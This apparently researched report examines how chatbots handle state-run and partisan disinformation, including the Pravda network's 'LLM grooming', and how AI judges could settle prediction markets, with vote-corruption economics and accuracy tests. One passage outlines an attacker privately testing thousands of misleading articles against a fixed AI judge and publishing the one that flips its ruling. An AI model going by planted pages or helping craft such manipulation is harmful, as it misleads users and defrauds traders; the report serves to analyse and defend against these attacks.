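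In July they put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access and to four search engines. NPR counted a chatbot's answer as a debunking if it challenged the story at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. Any other answer counted as a failure. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. All six rejected the premise of the monastery question.

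NPR used a more lenient standard to compare chatbots with search engines. A chatbot failed only if it didn't challenge the story at all, and a search engine failed only if every relevant link on its first page repeated the falsehood. Chatbots failed less often than search engines. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the links below them, although Google's summaries debunked most of the stories and Bing's did not.

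AI answers cited state-run and state-aligned media at about the same rate as ordinary search results, so the chatbots probably did better because of how they assessed what they found. When asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, for example, ChatGPT pointed out that the reported figures seemed to come from Chinese state media. Claude is a partial exception, because its failed answers cited state-aligned sources more often than its successful ones did. In an earlier audit, NewsGuard found that Claude repeated pro-Kremlin falsehoods in 15% of its answers to ordinary-sounding questions, citing Russian state-affiliated media each time.

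Google objected that such questions are rare and that many failed answers still gave users helpful context and links. NPR's example from Meta AI shows why added context may not help. The chatbot attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it. The chatbot did not mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation, so a reader who stopped after two paragraphs would have come away believing the story.

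Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, published less encouraging results in the same month. It asked several models about fake content and false claims that were circulating online, on subjects including wars and AI-generated images. The models gave misinformation both before and after Full Fact published articles on the claims. Publishing a correct page is therefore not always enough, because the chatbot must also find it, match it to the claim and give it more weight than the pages that repeat the falsehood.

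### The Pravda network

Concern about governments publishing material to influence chatbots' answers grew after researchers studied a Russian network called Pravda ("truth"). The French agency VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024 as a coordinated system of more than 190 websites. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a language model whose developers removed the network from their training data, reports that it published over 3.6 million articles that year. In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time.

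Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reported NewsGuard's conclusion that the network aimed to influence chatbots rather than persuade people directly. Other researchers named the tactic "LLM grooming". The main argument for this view is that nobody would publish so much for human readers, but software can republish articles at almost no cost, and a large number of pages may also help a site appear in ordinary searches. An article in Lawfare, a national security publication, describes propaganda outlets that optimise their stories for search engines, often with AI models as their main target. The same pages would also reach people who use those search engines, so the optimisation alone doesn't show whether an outlet is targeting chatbots or people.

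The competing explanation is that chatbots cited Pravda mainly when they found little else on a subject. In support of this, NPR reports that Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. NewsGuard's 33% figure doesn't contradict that finding, because it comes from prompts about the network's own false claims, some of which reliable outlets may never have covered.

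Both explanations could be true, since anyone trying to influence chatbots would succeed most on subjects that others had neglected. Researchers could measure how much the gaps matter by testing chatbots on a set of Pravda's claims, half of which reliable outlets had rebutted. If chatbots repeated mainly the unrebutted claims, better coverage would be the remedy, and blocking Pravda would leave the same gaps for the next network. If they repeated both kinds equally often, the number of planted pages would matter more. Neither result would show what the network's operators intended.

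### Why the tests disagree

The same chatbot can look reliable or unreliable depending on what researchers count as a failure. Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of their answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36% contained a factual error, so more than half of all the election answers failed without containing one.

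The think tank FDD (2026) asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about 180 questions on three international conflicts, and told them with every question to cite sources. It found "state-aligned propaganda" in 57% of the responses. But that count included Al Jazeera, which Qatar funds, along with Pravda and China Daily. There may also be good reason to cite a government's newspaper, for example to report that government's position.

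| Test | Subject | What counted against a chatbot | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, September 2026 | US election | Citing a partisan local site | 48% |
| Washington Post, October 2026 | US election | Citing the Ballot Brief | 22% (ChatGPT), 75% (Copilot) |
| Forum AI, May 2026 | US election | An error, bias or poor choice of sources | 90% |
| NPR, August 2026 | Foreign falsehoods | Not fully debunking the story | About 25% |
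| FDD, March 2026 | Foreign conflicts | Citing state-aligned media | 57% |

The subjects also differ in how much reliable information is available. Reporters from many countries cover the shelling of a famous monastery, while very few may cover a race for the House of Representatives. People have written about the ownership of Chinese state media for decades, but the Alaska Independent registered its website on 30 May, and the Juneau Independent's report on the site's owner appeared ten weeks later. This may be why ChatGPT recognised Chinese state media in NPR's test, while the chatbots in NewsGuard's audit almost never identified a partisan owner.

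Chatbots' answers also vary by language. NewsGuard found that leading chatbots spread pro-China falsehoods 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% of the time in English. Gardner reports significant gaps between answers to English and Spanish questions about the midterms. NPR asked its questions only in English, so chatbots may do worse in other languages than its results suggest.

### Labels, ownership and ranking

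One defence is to label the sources. Subscribers to NewsGuard's ratings can see a score beside each source that ChatGPT or Gemini cites. The Russian state news agency TASS scores 15 out of 100, with advice to "proceed with maximum caution". The browser extension costs $4.95 a month, so it mostly helps people who already worry about their sources. Users also see the score only after the chatbot has written its answer, and the score doesn't cover statements that don't come from the cited page. NPR cites a study in which the listed sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries.

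Disclosing who owns a source would be more useful for partisan local news. A chatbot could add that a Republican-aligned group publishes the site it is citing. Rival parties would find this easier to accept than a reliability score, because ownership is a fact anyone can check, while a score depends on the rater's judgement. Somebody would have to keep a register of owners up to date during a campaign, when new sites appear within weeks and some owners try to hide.

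Ownership also affects how much evidence a chatbot has. Suppose that a story is as likely to be true as false, and that a site is three times as likely to publish it if it is true than if it is false. If four independent sites publish it, they multiply the odds by 3⁴ = 81, and the story is about 99% likely to be true. If the four sites share an owner who sends them all the same article, they multiply the odds by only 3, and the probability is 75%. A chatbot that treats a network's sites as independent will be much too confident in the story.

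Changing how a system selects and ranks sources has the greatest effect, because it works before the chatbot writes anything and protects every user. The strictest version is an approved list, which NewsGuard uses in a chatbot it has launched that draws only on about 12,000 sites the company rates as reliable. NewsGuard claims that no hoaxes from Russian or Chinese disinformation networks will reach the chatbot's answers. This claim is too strong, since reliable outlets make mistakes and a model can misreport a good source. A list would probably have kept out the Ballot Brief, but it would also exclude an honest new local outlet until someone rated it. Political parties would also have reason to seek control of the list.

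A milder approach is to rank established sources higher and withhold an answer when only doubtful ones are available. Microsoft did something similar after NPR's test, when Bing stopped showing AI summaries for the failed questions that NPR had shared. But fixing the responses to questions in a published test doesn't protect people who ask different ones. Removing a network's pages from the training data, as TildeOpen's developers did, doesn't stop a chatbot from finding them when it searches.

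Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that asking a chatbot to look at the evidence and sources again usually produces a better answer. But the chatbot still can't read local reporting that newspapers block it from, so AI companies may need to pay for access.

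## AI judges for prediction markets

When an AI judge makes a false ruling in a prediction market, whoever bet on that outcome gets paid. This gives people a stronger incentive to mislead the judge than to mislead a chatbot, because the publisher of a misleading page gains only a little influence when a chatbot repeats it.

Traders in a prediction market buy and sell contracts that typically pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%, because anyone who thought the event more likely would have a reason to buy. The Yale thesis *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) cites evidence that market prices were closer to the result than polls 74% of the time across five US presidential elections. Trading on Polymarket, a leading market, exceeded $33 billion in 2025.

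A prediction market can't pay out until someone rules on what happened. At Kalshi, a US-regulated exchange, staff check sources specified in advance, and a committee handles ambiguous cases. Polymarket runs on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain by each repeating the same calculations. A program on a blockchain can't look up an election result directly, because the computers might receive different replies and end up with different records. Blockchain developers call whatever supplies outside facts an "oracle".

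The "oracle problem" is that blockchain users must trust whoever supplies outside data, although blockchains were meant to avoid the need to trust anyone. The 2025 review *Can artificial intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?* argues that the problem is only partly technical. Cryptography can prove that nobody altered a report on its way to the blockchain, but not that the report was true.

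### Bonds, disputes and votes

For most questions that need interpretation, Polymarket relies on UMA, a system in which holders of a digital token settle disputes.

1. Anyone can propose an answer by depositing a bond, usually $750.
2. Others have between two hours and two days to dispute it by depositing an equal bond. If nobody does, the answer stands.
3. If somebody does, the dispute can go to a vote of token holders, which takes two to four days. Votes count in proportion to the tokens behind them, and controlling the result takes 65% of the voting weight. Voters on the losing side forfeit some of their tokens.

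*What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (2026) found disputes in only 1,634 of 529,408 markets, or 0.31%. Disputes were rarest where a source reports a number directly. The rate rose to 1.64% where somebody had to interpret media coverage, for example to decide whether a public figure had mentioned a certain word. Many disputes are routine. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, examined 3,323 UMA votes and found that 54% ended in a ruling that the proposer had answered too early.

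### When corruption pays

Suppose that an attacker could gain π from a false ruling, that the tokens taking part in the vote are worth W, and that controlling the result takes a share α of them. The attacker then needs tokens worth αW. If a false vote meant losing those tokens, an attack would be unprofitable as long as

αW ≥ π, or equivalently W ≥ π/α.

If $20 million of tokens are voting and the threshold is 65%, control costs $13 million. An attacker would lose money by spending that to gain $5 million, but would profit if the gain were $15 million. Making the larger attack unprofitable would take about $23 million of voting tokens.

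An attacker can win far more than they bet. Once the result is obvious, contracts on the losing side cost almost nothing. An attacker who buys a million of them at 2 cents each spends $20,000 and collects $1 million if the vote wrongly names that side the winner.

Liu and colleagues compared the possible gain from attacking the vote with the cost for 3,029 disputed Polymarket markets. In 24 of them, the gain exceeded the value of the tokens needed to control the vote. They counted all the money at stake in the market as the gain, which is usually more than a single attacker could win. But they overstated the cost, because UMA doesn't confiscate the tokens of a majority that rules falsely. If the attacker's $13 million of tokens lost a fifth of their value after the scandal, the attack would cost $2.6 million.

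That fall in value is UMA's main defence. As Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* explains, the token is worth more when people trust the oracle, so every holder has a reason to vote for the true answer. Voters who own more tokens have a stronger reason. If a false ruling wiped $10 million off the value of all tokens, someone with 5% of them would lose $500,000 and could still profit from a $1 million bet, while someone with 30% would lose $3 million. Large holders therefore have the most power to corrupt a vote but also the most to lose, and they will vote honestly only while their bets are small compared with their tokens.

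### The Ukraine minerals contract

In March 2025 Polymarket had a contract on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. About $7 million had changed hands. According to CoinDesk (2025), the implied probability of "yes" jumped from 9% to 100% between 24 and 25 March, although there was no official agreement. Someone had proposed resolving the contract as "yes" too early, others had disputed the proposal, and the token holders upheld it. A trader who had bought $9,000 of "yes" contracts at 9 cents would have collected $100,000.

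Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* attributes the result to one large holder who cast many "yes" votes. Polymarket acknowledged that the ruling went against its users' expectations but did not refund them.

Cointelegraph's *Polymarket faces scrutiny over $7M Ukraine mineral deal bet* quotes a different explanation from a pseudonymous user, Tenadome. According to Tenadome, the deciding voters were the large holders who vote in every dispute, most of whom had links to UMA's team and did not bet on Polymarket. Tenadome said these voters ignored a clarification of the rules in order to collect their rewards and avoid a penalty.

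In both accounts, a few large holders are to blame, but the remedies differ. If a trader bought the result, Polymarket needs to make votes more expensive to control. If Tenadome is right, no one had to bribe voters, because a voter who expects the others to say "yes" avoids a penalty by saying "yes" too, whatever happened in Ukraine. In that case, raising the penalties would make the problem worse.

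### Contracts with two readings

Unlike the minerals contract, some markets have no right answer. Traders bet more than $200 million on whether Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, would wear a suit by the end of June 2025. That month he attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Several news outlets called the outfit a suit, but the final ruling was "no". A year later, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) reported that a market on peace with Iran was in dispute because an interim agreement might not count as "permanent". Liu and colleagues exclude such cases from their proofs because it would be unfair to punish voters for missing an answer that doesn't exist.

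Clearer contracts would help, and Free Systems' *Can AI Fix Bad Rules?* suggests using AI to find ambiguities before people sign an agreement. But in an earlier experiment, *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) showed four models the rules of 549 disputed markets and 549 undisputed ones, and the best model told them apart only 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Wen and colleagues think disputes come mainly from how events unfold. The suit dispute fits this explanation, since few people drafting the contract would have foreseen that particular jacket.

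### How accurate AI judges are

An AI judge is fast and cheap. UMA already has a bot that researches questions for about half a cent each and can answer "too early" when there is little evidence. Kota gives the bot's accuracy as about 90% in one passage and 78% in another, so it is unclear how accurate the bot is.

Chainlink, a company that sells oracle services, published its own test in *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development* (Vass, Ward and Zintus-art, 2025). GPT-4o judged 1,660 heavily traded Polymarket outcomes. It was right on 99.7% of sports questions but 84.3% of political ones, and it did poorly at putting events in order or counting them over a period. Kota points out that the test did not exclude outcomes the model might have learned in training.

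Wen and colleagues gave five models 259 disputed Polymarket cases, and Kota gave three models 1,189 questions from Kalshi.

| Test | Judge | Matched the official ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Vass and colleagues | GPT-4o with web search | 89.3% |
| Wen and colleagues | DeepSeek V3.1, the best of five | 89.6% |
| Kota | Best single model | 82.4% |
| Kota | Panel of three, voting independently | 83.4% |
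| Kota | Panel of three, after a debate | 76.1% |
| Kota | Panel, only when unanimous and confident | 97.9% |

As with Grok's fact-checks on X, agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a model would have scored a point for endorsing the "yes" ruling on the minerals deal. Wen and colleagues also relied on telling the models to ignore anything published after the vote, so some may have read the result. The models in all three tests are old, and current ones would probably make fewer reading and reasoning errors, but even a 2% error rate would mean the wrong people get paid in one market out of 50.

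### Fixing the model and prompt in advance

Andrew Hall, the Stanford political economist who worked on the study of perceived slant in chatbots, makes the fullest case for AI judges in a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*. A contract's creator would specify the exact model version and prompt, and the blockchain would record both before trading starts. Traders could inspect the judge and decline to trade if they disliked it. Nobody could change the rules later, and the model, unlike a token holder, would have no bet on the result. Hall accepts that the model would make mistakes, but thinks traders could allow for them in the price if they were predictable.

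This would help with ambiguous wording. Before betting on the suit, traders could show the model photographs of jackets and see which ones it counted as suits. The price would then partly reflect one model's idea of a suit, but anyone could test what that idea was.

Predictability also helps attackers, because they can test their attacks in advance. Suppose that one misleading article in 500 would change the model's ruling. An attacker could privately test 2,000 drafts at half a cent each, for $10. About four would work, and the attacker would need to publish only one where the model would find it. Hall recommends prompts that draw on many different sources, so that no single planted page decides the ruling. Keeping the prompt secret would make this testing harder, but traders could no longer inspect the prompt.

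The plan also depends on the model's supplier. Chainlink's *Lync bet*, a small project that settles bets with Google's Gemini, shows that such a market is simple to build, but Google controls the judge. A supplier can withdraw a model before a long contract ends, or change it without notice, as apparently happened on Grok's website in November 2025. An employee who could alter the model might also have bet on a market it will settle. Using a saved copy of an open-weight model largely avoids these problems.

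Even with a copy of the model, two runs may give different answers. When Wen and colleagues asked each question three times, Qwen Max gave the same answer every time in 96% of cases, but GPT-4o in only 64%. Bankless' *The Missing Layer in AI-Resolved Prediction Markets* argued in reply to Hall that AI judges would help only if others could reproduce their decisions. Someone would also have to save the pages the model read, since a later search may return different ones.

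### Sources that traders can move

A perfect judge can still give a false or unfair ruling if its source is wrong or out of date. Hall describes a contract on territory in Ukraine that depended on one online map, which someone allegedly edited to change the result. Another contract depended on when a US government website showed that the government shutdown had ended. The president signed the funding bill on 12 November 2025, but the website was not updated until the next day, and traders who had correctly picked the 12th lost.

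Traders can sometimes change the fact that a market settles on. In September 2025 The Defiant reported that Polymarket would settle price bets with Chainlink's automatic data feeds and keep UMA for disputes. That removed the voters from bitcoin price contracts, but *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) found signs that some traders move the price just before such a contract settles. This is profitable when a small price move decides a large bet. If $50,000 of buying lifts bitcoin above the contract's threshold for a few seconds, a trader with $200,000 at stake can profit even though the feed reports the price correctly. Settling on the average price over an hour would force the trader to hold the price up for much longer, though it would also smooth out genuine jumps.

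### Panels and appeals

A panel of models reduces dependence on one supplier, but it adds little accuracy. Kota's three models came from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta. If each were right 82% of the time and they made mistakes independently, a majority would be right

0.82³ + 3 × 0.82² × 0.18 ≈ 91%

of the time. The actual figure was 82.9%, or 83.4% when more confident models got more weight. The models often failed together: when DeepSeek's was wrong, Meta's was wrong too in 77% of cases. In one case, the search for whether a stock index had passed a certain level returned only old forecasts. All three models took the lack of confirmation as proof that it hadn't, and all three were wrong.

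The models were less accurate when they debated, but something other than the debate, perhaps a difference in the prompts, must explain most of the drop. Kota blames persuasive but wrong arguments. In the thesis's own data, however, debate changed almost as many wrong answers to correct ones (43) as correct answers to wrong ones (45). The debating models were already less accurate before they saw one another's answers. When all three agreed at that stage, they were right 80% of the time, compared with 88% for the independent panel.

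The panel was more useful for showing which answers might be wrong. The majority was right only 58% of the time when the independent models split two to one, but when they agreed and their average confidence was high, they were right on 551 of 563 questions. Kota therefore proposes automatically settling questions that meet both conditions, which make up 47% of the total, and sending the rest to people. The confidence cut-off was set using the same questions, so the method may do slightly worse on new ones.

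The 12 confident mistakes are why appeals should be allowed as well. Someone about to lose $5,000 to a false ruling will risk a $750 bond to dispute it, but someone about to lose $100 won't. In a small market with many small bettors, an error may therefore go undisputed unless they can share the bond.

If token holders hear appeals against an AI judge's rulings, an attacker can dispute a correct ruling and buy the vote, so the AI adds no protection against a rich attacker. If the company's staff hear them, traders have to trust the company, as they already do at Kalshi. Liu and colleagues propose combining a token vote with a trusted reviewer. Token holders would vote on a dispute only after committing enough tokens to satisfy W ≥ π/α, and the reviewer could later confiscate the tokens of those who voted falsely and compensate those who lost money. In their simulations, rewards of about $480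 or less attracted enough voters in 99% of the markets that could meet the condition, even if each voter spent around 20 minutes checking the facts. With AI doing most of the checking, that figure fell to about $20.

The proof that corruption wouldn't pay assumes that somebody reports every false ruling and that the reviewer always judges correctly. A trader who can't afford to buy the vote would then have a reason to bribe the reviewer, and the formula doesn't include the price of that bribe.
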